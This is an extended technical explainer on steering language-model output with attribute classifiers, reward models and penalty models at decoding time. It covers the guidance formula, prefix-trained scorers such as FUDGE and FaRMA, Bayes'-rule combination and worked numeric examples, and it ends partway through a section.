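# Guiding a language model with attribute classifiers and a penalty for excess

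## How a classifier can guide a language model as it writes

Classifier-guided decoding steers a language model's output without retraining the model. Before each word is chosen, the language model computes a probability for every possible next word, and a second, usually much smaller model scores those words for a wanted property, such as a positive tone or relevance to a topic. The system then raises the probability of the words that score well and picks from the adjusted list. Most research on the technique has aimed to prevent toxic language or to control sentiment, topic and formality. Some systems add a third model whose score counts against a word, because a push toward almost any property can go too far.

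### Tokens, logits and probabilities

A language model works in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. The unfinished text up to a given token is the prefix. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the prefix "So long and thanks for" as an example and, to keep the arithmetic small, assumes a vocabulary of only four words: "all", "the", "your" and "that". Real vocabularies hold tens of thousands of tokens. The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each candidate for the next token. Logits can be positive or negative, and in the example they are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5.

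The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results. This gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The model can always take the most likely token, which tends to give generic and repetitive text, or it can draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, which most systems do in some form. The model then adds the chosen token to the prefix and repeats the calculation.

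Guidance methods mostly work with the natural logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities (−0.81 for "all" and −2.51 for "that"). These are convenient because adding a number to a log-probability multiplies the underlying probability, so a system can combine several influences on a token by adding them. Logits and log-probabilities differ only by a constant that is the same for every token at a given step (2.01 here). Softmax cancels this constant, so a system can add its scores to either.

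### The general formula

The base model is the language model under guidance, and its weights stay fixed throughout. An attribute classifier is a model that estimates whether a text has, or will have when finished, the wanted property. A penalty model is a second scorer, whose output the system subtracts to discourage an excess or a side effect of that property. Each candidate token gets a new score:

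new score = base log-probability + guidance strength × attribute score − penalty weight × penalty score

Applying softmax to the new scores renormalises the probabilities, so that they sum to one again. When both multipliers are zero, the base model writes as it would without guidance. Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026) use this form in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* to make news headlines more engaging.

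Suppose someone wants "So long and thanks for" to continue as a warm, personal note, and has a penalty model that detects gushing. The table uses invented scores, a guidance strength of 2 and a penalty weight of 1.

| Candidate | Base probability | Attribute score | Probability with guidance only | Penalty score | Probability with guidance and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
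| the | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| your | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| that | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.07 |

Guidance alone makes "your" the most likely word. The penalty removes part of that gain without ruling the word out. The probabilities change only when the candidates' scores differ, so they would stay the same if all four had an attribute score of 0.9.

The effect of a multiplier depends on the range of the scores. With scores between 0 and 1, a guidance strength of 2 can raise one token's odds against another by at most a factor of e², about 7.4. *DEXPERTS* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) also used a strength of 2 for toxicity, but its score was the difference between the logits of two small language models, which has no fixed limit, so the same strength can have a much larger effect.

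### Over-amplification

A neutral headline in the data of Aperstein and colleagues reads "Lawsuit says North Carolina bathroom law still harmful". When told to exaggerate it, the language model GPT-4o-mini wrote "You won't believe the impact of North Carolina's bathroom law." The second version is fluent and clearly meant to engage the reader, but it omits the lawsuit and the claim of harm, which were the news. This is an example of over-amplification, which is output that shows more of the wanted attribute than is appropriate, even if it is fluent. How much is appropriate depends on the use, and an editor at a wire service will accept less exaggeration than one at a tabloid.

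Aperstein and colleagues assume that clickbait differs from legitimate engagement in degree rather than kind. They treat curiosity, emphasis and questions as ordinary tools of journalism that become a problem when a headline uses them out of proportion to the story. Their design therefore treats restraint as a matter of how strongly to guide the model.

Guidance can also make text less fluent. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a reply to a request for gardening advice, "Tomatoes need sun water good grow," which is on topic but ungrammatical. In other cases, the text can fail to show the intended attribute, as when a headline meant to be livelier comes back as a flat paraphrase of the original.

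Increasing the guidance strength fixes a flat paraphrase but also causes the other two faults, which need different remedies. A measure of fluency can catch the tomato sentence. It will probably miss the overblown headline, and so will the attribute classifier, because the headline scores high on engagement. Catching the headline requires a separate judgement of excess, either from human readers or from a model trained to recognise it, which is why a penalty model is used.

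### Perplexity and KL divergence

The usual stand-in for fluency is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(sum of the log-probabilities of the N tokens) / N)

If the judging model gives every token a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity is 20. Lower values mean more predictable text. Researchers normally measure perplexity with a different model from the one that generated the text. Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 XL to score unguided text from the smaller GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, and got a perplexity of 25.45.

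Perplexity can detect incoherent text, but it is a poor measure of subtler differences in quality because predictable text is not necessarily well written. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) had models complete couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets. The unguided model's lines had an average perplexity of 44.3, while Shakespeare's own had 333.8, because the model used to measure perplexity had learned from modern English. Perplexity can also miss damage that people notice. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) steered GPT-2 toward positive or negative sentiment. Perplexity barely changed, from 42.1 without guidance to 41.8 with it, but human ratings of fluency fell from 3.54 to 2.79 on a five-point scale.

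Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far guidance has moved the probabilities from those of the base model. For one step, each token's new probability is multiplied by the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, and the results are added up. The sum is zero when nothing has changed and grows as the two sets of probabilities become more different. In the example above, it is 0.18 with guidance alone and 0.08 once the penalty applies. The penalty reduces the divergence in this example because it falls hardest on the word that guidance had promoted. A penalty on a word that the base model already favoured would increase the divergence instead. KL divergence does not measure whether the change was an improvement.

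The guidance formula adds scores to log-probabilities because doing so solves a trade-off. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for the probabilities that maximise the average score minus a penalty, which is the KL divergence from the base model divided by a number β. The exact solution is the base probability multiplied by exp(β × score), then renormalised. Taking logarithms gives the guidance formula, with β as the guidance strength. The paper applies this to whole responses, but the algebra is the same for a single token. A small β keeps the text close to what the base model would have written, and a large one lets the score dominate. For a given KL divergence from the base model, no other adjustment gets a higher average score. Most of the difficulties with guidance arise when text gets a high score it doesn't deserve.

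### Prompting, fine-tuning and guidance

The obvious alternative is to prompt the model with a request such as "write a livelier headline". This changes the prefix but not the model's weights, and it needs no extra models. But the model may follow the request only loosely, and small changes of wording can shift the result a good deal, a problem that Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, count among the main reasons for interest in decoding methods. A prompt also can't set the strength of the effect precisely, because nobody can say in advance how much livelier "slightly livelier" will make the headline.

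Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on examples of the desired text. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, note that this can make the model worse at text unlike the new examples, that the work does not carry over to another model, and that training very large models may cost too much.

Guidance leaves the base model unchanged and puts the control in a separate component, so the operator can adjust the guidance strength for each request or turn it off. Yang and Klein point out that the same classifier can guide a better base model, provided the old and new models split text into tokens the same way, and that several classifiers can be combined by adding their log-probabilities. Newer work suggests that guidance can beat careful prompting, at least for small models. Kim, Kang and Kim (2026), in *SyRuP*, used token-level scores to make models of up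 to 8 billion parameters follow their standing instructions more closely. On one benchmark, graded by another language model, the method outperformed prompting and rival decoding methods in all 15 combinations of model and task. On a second benchmark, where a program checks whether the response obeys each instruction, it only matched the best of them.

The scorers add computation at every token because they run while the text is being written. How much they add depends on their size relative to the base model. Deng and Raffel calculated that with GPT-2 Large as the base model, their small scorer made generation take 3.4 times as much computation, but with the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA it added only about 3%. The operator also needs to see the base model's next-token probabilities, and companies that sell access to their models do not always show them in full. When Liu and colleagues steered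 a version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid service, they could see and adjust only the top 100 tokens at each step, but this was enough to cut toxicity sharply. No setting guarantees the attribute, because the classifier is only estimating how an unfinished text will turn out.

### From small classifiers to reward models

Systems that reweighted a model's words with an outside score existed by 2017, but they tended to control the text poorly or make it less fluent. In 2019 Dathathri and colleagues instead altered the base model's internal activations at every step, using gradients from a small classifier (the directions of change that would raise its score). This worked but was slow. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) returned to reweighting, with a small language model as the classifier, and generated text more than 30 times as fast. In 2021 *FUDGE* trained its classifier on unfinished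 text, and *DEXPERTS* subtracted the output of a model trained on unwanted text. From 2023 the guiding model was increasingly a reward model, trained to output a rating instead of a yes-or-no label. Deng and Raffel still used theirs for toxicity and sentiment, but the methods of 2024 and 2025 that *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews, among them ARGS, Controlled Decoding, PAD and GenARM, mostly aim at human preferences in general. GenARM's reward model rates individual tokens, which avoids applying a model trained on complete responses to fragments. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses gradients again, this time from reward models. *FastGuide* (2026) applies reward guidance to diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions in a text instead of writing strictly from left to right. The guidance calculation takes up most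 of the running time there, so *FastGuide* computes it once and reuses it for several tokens. The headline system of Aperstein and colleagues, also from 2026, still uses classifiers, two small ones trained on unfinished headlines.

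## Training a classifier to score unfinished text

The guidance formula needs an attribute score at every token, when most of the text does not exist yet. Most labelled data consists of finished texts, such as reviews marked positive or negative, or pairs of answers with one marked as better. A classifier trained on these can be accurate on whole texts but inaccurate on their first few words.

### Why classifiers trained on finished texts misjudge prefixes

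Training on finished texts leaves the scores of prefixes undetermined. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves this for reward models trained on pairs of answers. This training, known as the Bradley–Terry method, adjusts the model so that the preferred answer in each pair tends to score higher. The objective uses only the scores of complete answers, so two reward models can give the same score to every finished text but arbitrarily different scores to the prefixes. In the paper's extreme example, a reward model gives zero to every prefix and the correct score to the complete answer. It fits the training data perfectly, but guidance with it could affect only the base model's choice of the last token.

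What real reward models learn from whole texts carries over to fragments, but weakly. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, took pairs of chatbot answers, cut both to the same length and checked how often a reward model gave the higher score to the opening of the preferred answer. It did so 57% of the time with five tokens and 60% with 50, compared with 50% for guessing.

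Some of that shortfall is unavoidable, since a good answer and a bad one can begin in much the same way. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) tested a classifier that detects when a summary departs from its source document, both before and after training it on prefixes. The classifier's F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 100, combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that were right. On prefixes covering less than about a third of a sentence, F1 rose from 4.9 to 27.0, so the short prefixes contained usable information that the original classifier had missed. Some of the gain may come from extra training data, because the classifier also improved on complete sentences.

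### FUDGE turns every prefix into a training example

Yang and Klein proposed a simple remedy, FUDGE, in 2021. It takes a finished text with a known label and turns each of its prefixes into a separate training example with the same label. A formal letter of 200 tokens becomes 200 examples marked "formal", ranging from one token to the whole letter. The classifier therefore learns to estimate the probability that a text will have the attribute once it is finished. During generation, FUDGE appends each candidate token to the prefix, uses the classifier to estimate this probability, and multiplies it by the base model's probability for the token. The multiplication follows from Bayes' rule.

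A classifier that predicts whether the finished text will have an attribute can favour words that make the attribute likely to appear later. In one test, GPT-2 Medium had to continue "The issue focused on" with something about space, as defined by a list of space-related words. It wrote of "a mysterious ship that would land on Earth". "Earth" was on the list and "ship" was not, but a mention of Earth could easily follow a mysterious ship. A classifier that judged only the words written so far would have had no basis for favouring "ship". In another test, a line of verse had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables, "clear" would have come too early, so the model wrote "pretty" first and reached "clear" on the tenth.

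### The three original experiments

The topic experiment covered seven topics and 20 openings, with three 80-token continuations for each combination. The classifier, a small recurrent network, took a prefix and a topic word and estimated whether the word would appear later. Counting the topic words would have rewarded a model for simply repeating them, so Yang and Klein counted distinct words from a second, hidden list of related terms. FUDGE's texts contained 0.59 of these on average, compared with 0.48 for the gradient-based method of Dathathri and colleagues (PPLM) and 0.22 for the unguided model. Human judges comparing FUDGE with PPLM rated 74% of FUDGE's texts and 45% of PPLM's as on topic, with similar fluency. FUDGE generated the whole set in 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours.

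For the couplets, the model received the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. It had to write a second line that was in iambic pentameter (ten syllables, alternately unstressed and stressed), rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. FUDGE used a separate classifier for each condition and added up their log-probabilities. It succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned version of the base model and 0% for both the unguided model and PPLM. It did so even though the classifiers' training data, 10 million texts sampled from GPT-2 Medium, contained practically no couplets that met all three conditions. With FUDGE, a grammar model's average rating fell from 0.52 to 0.44.

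The translation experiment asked for more formal English from transcripts of casual Spanish conversation. A separate classifier rated formality from 0 to 1. BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations on a scale of 0 to 100, gave an indication of whether the translation kept the original meaning. FUDGE raised formality from 0.45 to 0.51 and BLEU from 16.98 to 17.96. A pipeline that translated first and then rewrote the translation in a formal style scored 0.96 for formality, but its BLEU fell to 7.87 because the rewriting model lost much of the original meaning. FUDGE made modest changes, often only to punctuation or capitalization.

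These results are now mainly of historical interest, because current models can write a couplet or a formal translation when asked, and there is little reason to use GPT-2 Medium for either. The part of FUDGE that later systems kept is training classifiers on prefixes.

### Why boosting topic words led to repetition

Yang and Klein also tried a cruder method on the topic task, which added a fixed bonus to the logit of every listed word. To choose the size of the bonus, they tested several values on a separate fantasy topic:

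| Bonus | Listed words used per text | Distinct words as a share of all words | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 34.9 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 34.7 |
| 8 | 1.90 | 0.04 | 14.5 |
| 16 | 2.32 | 0.01 | 8.4 |

A bonus of 4 multiplies a listed word's odds against any unlisted word by about 55, and a bonus of 8 multiplies them by about 3,000. The multiplier is the same at every position, no matter how often the text has already used the word. A bonus large enough to bring in "dragon" where it is unlikely makes it far too likely where it already fits, so the text ends up repeating the listed words. Perplexity improved as the text got worse, because repeated words are easy to predict.

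Even the value of 4, which looked safe on the fantasy topic, failed on the seven test topics. The share of distinct words was 0.16, compared with 0.35 without guidance, and human judges rated fluency at 2.50 out of 5, compared with 4.21 for FUDGE. FUDGE takes the prefix into account and also raises the score of words that only lead toward the topic. Once a topic word is likely to follow whichever word comes next, all the candidates score about the same, so the guidance weakens.

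### What is wrong with inherited labels

A prefix labelled according to the whole text may contain no evidence for that label. For example, "The film was" can begin a positive or a negative review. If 60 of the 100 reviews that begin this way are positive, the classifier should predict a 0.6 probability that the review is positive, even though each training label is either positive or negative. But nearly all longer prefixes are unique, so each appears with only one label, which a large classifier can memorise.

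*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) objects that a prefix's score should be an average over its possible continuations, whereas a label inherited from the finished text reflects only one of them. This objection is weaker if all the texts come from one fixed model, because each observed outcome is then an unbiased sample of that average. Errors cancel out with enough data, though individual labels stay noisy. *Length Value Model* (2026), which predicts at each token how much longer a response will run, relies on this property. *Sparse Junction Steering* reduces the noise by requiring only that the predictions along a text match its final reward in aggregate, which leaves the score of any single prefix less tightly determined.

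For some attributes, it is wrong to give unfinished text the label of the full text. A summary can be accurate for 20 words and false in the last two, and the accurate opening would inherit the label "false". Harary and colleagues instead located the first unsupported phrase in each summary. They labelled prefixes ending before the phrase as accurate and those reaching its end or beyond as inaccurate, and left out any that stopped partway through it. Their classifier therefore estimates whether a sensible and accurate completion still exists, not whether the base model is likely to write one. When they used it to penalise unsupported tokens, a language model with 3 billion parameters matched the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family in about half the memory. This way of labelling suits faults that later words cannot undo, such as a false statement or an insult. It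 would be hard to apply to tone, because no single phrase marks where the tone goes wrong.

### Giving short prefixes less weight

The cheapest remedy keeps inherited labels but reduces the influence of short prefixes. Deng and Raffel weighted each prefix's squared error by its length in tokens:

loss = (sum over t of t × (predicted score at token t − final score)²) / (1 + 2 + … + length)

In a text of 20 tokens, the complete text gets 9.5% of the weight, the first token gets 0.5%, and the first ten prefixes together get 26%. The rule assumes that information accumulates evenly. But when a review opens with "Terrible", the first word already shows the reviewer's opinion, and it still gets as little weight as an opening "The".

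Xie and colleagues weighted pairs of prefixes by their content, using scores from an existing reward model. They dropped a pair if the scores contradicted its inherited preference, and otherwise gave it more weight the larger the gap between the two scores. With this weighting and a 3-billion-parameter base model, guidance that chose among multi-token chunks won or tied 74% of comparisons against unguided text, up from 68%. Token-level guidance rose only from 56.3% to 57.0%. The reward model was itself trained on whole texts, so its scores for prefixes are also in doubt. Xie and colleagues defend the choice by showing that the preferences of strong reward models matched those of GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 more than 65% of the time at every prefix length.

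### Predicting the expected final score

In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) defined a prefix's score as the average final reward if the base model completed the text from that point. They proved that FUDGE's training method converges to this score under certain regularity conditions, provided the training texts are samples from the base model. If the method were trained on human writing, its scores would instead reflect how people finish such texts, which may be quite different from how the model does.

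Mudgal and colleagues also proposed CD-Q, a second way to learn the target. The expected score of a prefix must equal the average expected score after one more token, weighted by the base model's probabilities. If the next token leads to a score of 0.9 with probability 0.7 and to 0.2 with probability 0.3, the prefix should score 0.69. CD-Q trains the scorer to satisfy this equation at every step and to match the real reward at the end. It can learn from text written by anyone, but it needs the base model's probabilities during training. When the reward was the length of the response, CD-Q's predictions were much less noisy than those of FUDGE-style training.

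Learning to score prefixes made both scorers less accurate on finished answers. Given two finished answers, they picked the one people had preferred 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model they had learned from. Using the scorers to choose individual tokens did little to improve helpfulness and harmlessness, but using them to choose among blocks of about 32 tokens worked much better.

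The target depends on the base model, so Rashid and colleagues argued that every new base model would require a new scorer. But Mudgal and colleagues found that a scorer trained for the smallest model in Google's PaLM 2 family also worked with two larger ones without retraining.

Other work learns the same target in different ways. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) samples continuations of partial step-by-step solutions to learn the probability that the final answer will be correct. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) trains a single reward model to give the expected final reward at every token and the actual reward at the end. The change in expected reward from one token to the next shows how much each token contributed to the final reward.

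Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, avoided prefix training. They fitted a hidden Markov model, a much simpler text model, to imitate the base model. Their classifier gives each word in the vocabulary a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights of all the words in a text. Because the classifier is so simple, they could compute its average score over every possible continuation from the hidden Markov model exactly, and mostly in advance. Generation took about 10% longer per token, and adapting the system to each of 76 fictional characters took about three seconds. But multiplication ignores word order, so the classifier gives "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" the same score.

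### The average outcome or the best one

To fix the fault they had identified in full-text reward models, Rashid and colleagues developed PARGS, which uses a reward model trained on pairs of prefixes. In each pair, the preferred prefix was the one from the preferred full answer. On summaries of Reddit posts, PARGS received an average reward of 2.36 from a separate reward model, against 1.57 for ARGS, which applies a full-text reward model to prefixes. In English-to-German translation, ARGS appeared to lower BLEU from 31.7 to 29.4 and PARGS to raise it to 33.2, but the margins of error were over 3 points. Generating ten complete texts and keeping the best still produced much higher rewards than PARGS on the two dialogue and general-writing tasks.

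A year later, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* that their own remedy, inherited preferences, can rank prefixes wrongly. When the best answer shares its opening with several poor ones, that opening loses most of its comparisons. Ranking prefixes by expected score can also rule out the best text. In the paper's example, one prefix is equally likely to lead to a text scoring 6 or one scoring −6, and another always leads to a text scoring 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so the expected score favours the second prefix, which cannot lead to the text scoring 6.

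Avoiding the −6 is a mistake only if guidance continues after the current token, since it can then steer the text toward the 6. The 2024 paper gives the exact rule for sampling whole texts in line with their rewards, which weights each prefix by the average of exp(guidance strength × final score) over its continuations. Summing over all continuations takes too much computation in practice, but this example is small enough to work out. At a strength of 1, the weights are about 202 for the risky prefix and 55 for the safe one. At 0.1, they are 1.19 and 1.49, so the order reverses. The expected score is therefore a good guide when guidance is weak, and the best reachable score is a good guide when it is strong.

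FaRMA, a 2025 method by Rashid and colleagues, scores each prefix by the best score reachable from it, training the prefix's score to equal the highest score among its one-token extensions. Summaries guided by FaRMA had an average reward of 2.05, against 1.56 for PARGS and 1.15 for Controlled Decoding. This was about the same as the reward for two methods that fine-tune the base model. In dialogue, FaRMA's lead over PARGS (1.80 against 1.63) was within the margin of error. These tests used 100 and 50 prompts and models of at most 2.8 billion parameters. One risk of the method is that taking the maximum over a whole vocabulary tends to select tokens whose scores are overestimated.

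### Making the scores cheap

FUDGE scored up to 200 candidates at every step. If the classifier has to reprocess the whole text for each candidate, the computation soon becomes unmanageable. Scoring 20 candidates per step for a 100-token text would mean processing about 101,000 tokens. Deng and Raffel used a reward model that processes text only from left to right, so adding a token never changes the calculations for earlier ones. The system stores those calculations and processes only the new candidates, which total 2,000 tokens in this example. The stored data takes up memory for each candidate, which limits how many texts the system can generate at once.

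In *DIRECTOR*, Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022) replaced the separate classifier with a second output layer in the language model that scores every token in the vocabulary in one pass. They tested it on a chatbot with 400 million parameters against a FUDGE-style classifier and a reranker, which picks the best of several complete replies. One test used toxic prompts, and the other checked whether the chatbot contradicted itself. They used independent classifiers to evaluate the replies.

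| Method | Safe replies | Seconds per reply | Replies without contradiction | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 61% | 0.23 | 77% | 0.20 |
| Reranker | 75% | 0.25 | 87% | 0.20 |
| FUDGE | 63% | 1.99 | 88% | 7.35 |
| DIRECTOR | 90% | 0.32 | 92% | 0.19 |
| DIRECTOR, language model frozen | 78% | 0.52 | 91% | 0.24 |

The main version of DIRECTOR also trains the language model's own weights, so it is partly a form of fine-tuning. When those weights were frozen, as in guidance proper, the gain in safe replies over the unguided model shrank from about 30 percentage points to 17, though the replies remained about as free of contradiction. Another problem is that a training text has only one next token at each position, so the scores of all the other tokens go untrained. Arora and colleagues added a term that pulls those scores toward 0.5, and the share of safe replies rose to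 93%.

FaRMA also scores the whole vocabulary at once. It generated 100 summaries in 5 minutes, compared with 31 for PARGS. Outside text generation, *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) attached a small scoring network to a frozen model that recommends items by generating their codes. The Chinese video platform Kuaishou uses the system.

### Checks before use

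Developers should measure the classifier's accuracy separately for short, medium and long prefixes, because a single figure hides the problem that prefix training is meant to solve. Inaccurate prefixes tend to be longer, since longer text has more room for an error, so a classifier can score well just by responding to length. Harary and colleagues prevented this in one of their two test sets by including equal numbers of accurate and inaccurate prefixes at each length.

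Calibration matters as much as accuracy because guidance uses the size of a score as well as its rank. Among ten-token prefixes that score about 0.3, roughly 30% should lead to finished texts with the attribute. Developers can test this by having the base model complete each prefix many times and labelling the results. After two or three tokens, a good classifier's scores will rarely be far from the overall average, and confident scores that early suggest that guidance will distort the opening words. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) uses a quicker check, the correlation between partial and final rewards on 50 prompts. Correlation can show that a scorer ranks prefixes sensibly, but it would not reveal scores that are consistently too extreme.

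The classifier should also use the same tokenizer as the base model. Otherwise the same token ID can stand for different pieces of text in the two models, making the scores meaningless. Converting each candidate back to text and retokenizing it avoids this, but can change earlier tokens and invalidate the cached computations. The classifier may also receive words cut off at points that never occurred in its training data.

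Finally, the test set should include text from the base model. Yang and Klein trained their topic and couplet classifiers on GPT-2's own output, but they trained their formality classifier on human writing about entertainment and music, and the formality experiment showed the smallest improvement. The test set should also include samples generated under guidance, because guidance leads the model to prefixes it would seldom produce unaided.

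## Combining the classifier's score with the model's word choice

Bayes' rule is the correct way to combine the base model's probability for a token with the classifier's estimate of whether the finished text will have the desired attribute. Many systems depart from it, usually by giving the classifier more influence.

### The rule from Bayes' theorem

For any prefix, candidate token and attribute,

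P(token | prefix, attribute) = P(token | prefix) × P(attribute | prefix + token) / P(attribute | prefix)

The vertical bar means "given". On the right, the base model supplies the first factor and the classifier supplies the second. The divisor is the same for every candidate, so the system can leave it out and rescale the products to sum to one. Taking logarithms gives the general formula, with a guidance strength of 1 and the logarithm of the classifier's probability as the attribute score.

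Suppose the attribute is "engaging" and a headline can continue with one of three words:

| | reports | reveals | shocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Classifier probability | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Guided, strength 1 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Guided, strength 3 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

If the base model finishes this headline 1,000 times without guidance, about 600 versions continue with "reports", and 120 of those are engaging. Another 180 engaging versions continue with "reveals" and 90 with "shocking". Of these 390 engaging headlines, 31% continue with "reports". If the classifier is exact, strength 1 therefore reproduces the base model's engaging headlines in their original proportions.

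If the classifier is exact and the attribute is yes-or-no, no stronger guidance is needed. Every finished text will have the attribute, because the classifier assigns a probability of zero to any final token that would leave the text without it.

### Counting the same evidence more than once

A strength of 3 cubes the classifier's probabilities, which increases its ratio of "shocking" to "reports" from 4.5 to 91. "Shocking", the most extreme word, overtakes "reveals" as the most probable at a strength of about 2.7 and has 95% of the probability at 10. Cubing would be correct if three readers judged each headline independently and all three had to find it engaging, but the system has only one classifier and counts its score three times.

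Researchers have disagreed about whether to use a multiplier to strengthen the classifier's influence. Yang and Klein left the strength at 1 in FUDGE because a multiplier departs from Bayes' rule. Krause and colleagues set it above 1 in GeDi to push harder toward the desired class. Sitdikov, Balagansky and colleagues (2022), in *Classifiers are Better Experts for Controllable Text Generation*, found the setting crucial and criticised FUDGE for leaving it out. Classifiers are often too cautious about unfinished text, and a higher strength can make up for that. But it also magnifies the classifier's mistakes, and setting it too high makes the text less fluent.

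### Log-probabilities or raw probabilities

Some systems add the classifier's probability instead of its logarithm. Deng and Raffel, for example, add a reward predicted by a model trained on ratings between 0 and 1. In the headline example, adding raw probabilities at strength 3 gives 0.25, 0.41 and 0.34, so "reveals" is still the most likely word. "Shocking" overtakes it only when the strength reaches about 3.7.

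Raw probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so at strength 3 they can change the relative likelihood of two tokens by a factor of at most about 20. Logarithms have no lower bound, so at the same strength a token with a classifier probability of 0.001 becomes a billion times less likely relative to one with a probability of 1. This effectively bans the token, which is useful against slurs but harmful if the classifier has misjudged an ordinary word. However, raw probabilities don't reproduce Bayes' rule exactly at any strength. At strength 1, they leave "reports" as the most likely word, with a probability of 0.48.

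Sitdikov and colleagues compared two ways to steer a model away from toxicity with a classifier that outputs x, the probability that a text is toxic. One multiplies each token's probability by 1 − x, the probability that the text is not toxic, which follows from Bayes' rule. The other divides by x. If x is 1% for one token and 10% for another, multiplying by 1 − x favours the safer token by a factor of only 1.1, while dividing by x favours it by a factor of 10. On 1,000 non-toxic prompts, division removed more toxicity and gave better perplexity, probably because most continuations of a harmless prompt have a low x, and 1 − x barely separates them.

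Division has no upper bound, however, so a word's score keeps rising the further the word is from the unwanted class. In one of the paper's samples, at a strength of 10, the model continued the prompt "Her death was first" with "celebrated widely nationwide thanks to her remarkable accomplishments in science and public service".

### How many candidates to score

To limit the computation per token, FUDGE scores only the base model's 200 most likely candidates. On the topic task, Yang and Klein also tried 100 and 400. The average number of related topic words per text was 0.54 with 100 candidates, 0.59 with 200 and 0.61 with 400, and perplexity showed no consistent trend. Sitdikov and colleagues used 100 candidates.

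A shortlist also keeps guidance from promoting words that don't fit the context. At a strength of 5, a classifier probability of 0.9 instead of 0.2 multiplies a token's odds by more than 1,800. That can move a word ahead of "reports" even if the base model rated it a thousand times less likely, and such words are often nonsense in context. In DExperts, Liu and colleagues therefore discard the base model's unlikely tokens before adding any scores. However, guidance fails when no token on the shortlist suits the attribute, which is one reason Yang and Klein give for why FUDGE can't guarantee success.

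The classifier that Sitdikov and colleagues used had to reprocess the text for every candidate. Their method was about as fast as GeDi and DExperts for texts of up to 50 tokens but slower for longer ones. To save time, they tried guiding only where the base model's entropy was high, meaning its probability was spread over many tokens. Skipping the most predictable half of the steps made little difference to toxicity. Guiding every second token was marginally worse, and the model can still produce a toxic word at any unguided step.

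### Several attributes at once

Adding the log-probabilities of several classifiers multiplies their probabilities. The product equals the probability of getting all the attributes only if they are independent, given the prefix and the candidate. Suppose that after a certain word a headline has a 0.6 chance of being engaging and a 0.6 chance of being surprising. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.36. If they always occur together, it is 0.6, and adding the second classifier just doubles the guidance strength of the first. For attributes that conflict, such as "brief" and "detailed", the product overstates the chance of getting both.

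FUDGE's topic control needed a further adjustment, because adding the log-probabilities for every word in a list of space-related words would steer the model toward a text that contains all of them. Yang and Klein instead asked for four words drawn at random from the list, which on average means multiplying the sum by four and dividing it by the length of the list. This scaling factor acts as a guidance strength. When they asked for eight words, the number of related topic words per text rose from 0.59 to 0.76, but perplexity rose from 40.7 to 56.5.

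The headline system of Aperstein and colleagues also uses two guides at once, one for engagement and one for clickbait. The two scores are probably not independent, since the same words can raise both.

### Why correct steps can add up to the wrong texts

Rescaling is easy for one token because the system can sum the products over the vocabulary. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) notes that a full sequence needs additional methods, since there are too many possible texts to sum over. Guidance therefore corrects one token at a time, and the product of these corrections may not give the intended distribution over whole texts.

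With an exact classifier at strength 1, the probabilities of the individual steps multiply to the base model's probability for the whole text, times the probability that this text has the attribute, divided by a constant. This is because Bayes' rule divides at each step by P(attribute | prefix), which is also the classifier's probability from the step before, so the two cancel when the steps are multiplied together.

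*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how this can fail. A model writes three digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and exactly one must be 1. Three texts qualify, so each should appear a third of the time. Software that forces a model to produce valid computer code or data usually just bans any token that would make a valid text impossible. The last two columns extend the example to an exact classifier.

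| Text | Intended | Banning invalid tokens | Exact classifier, strength 1 | Exact classifier, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| 010 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| 100 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/9 |

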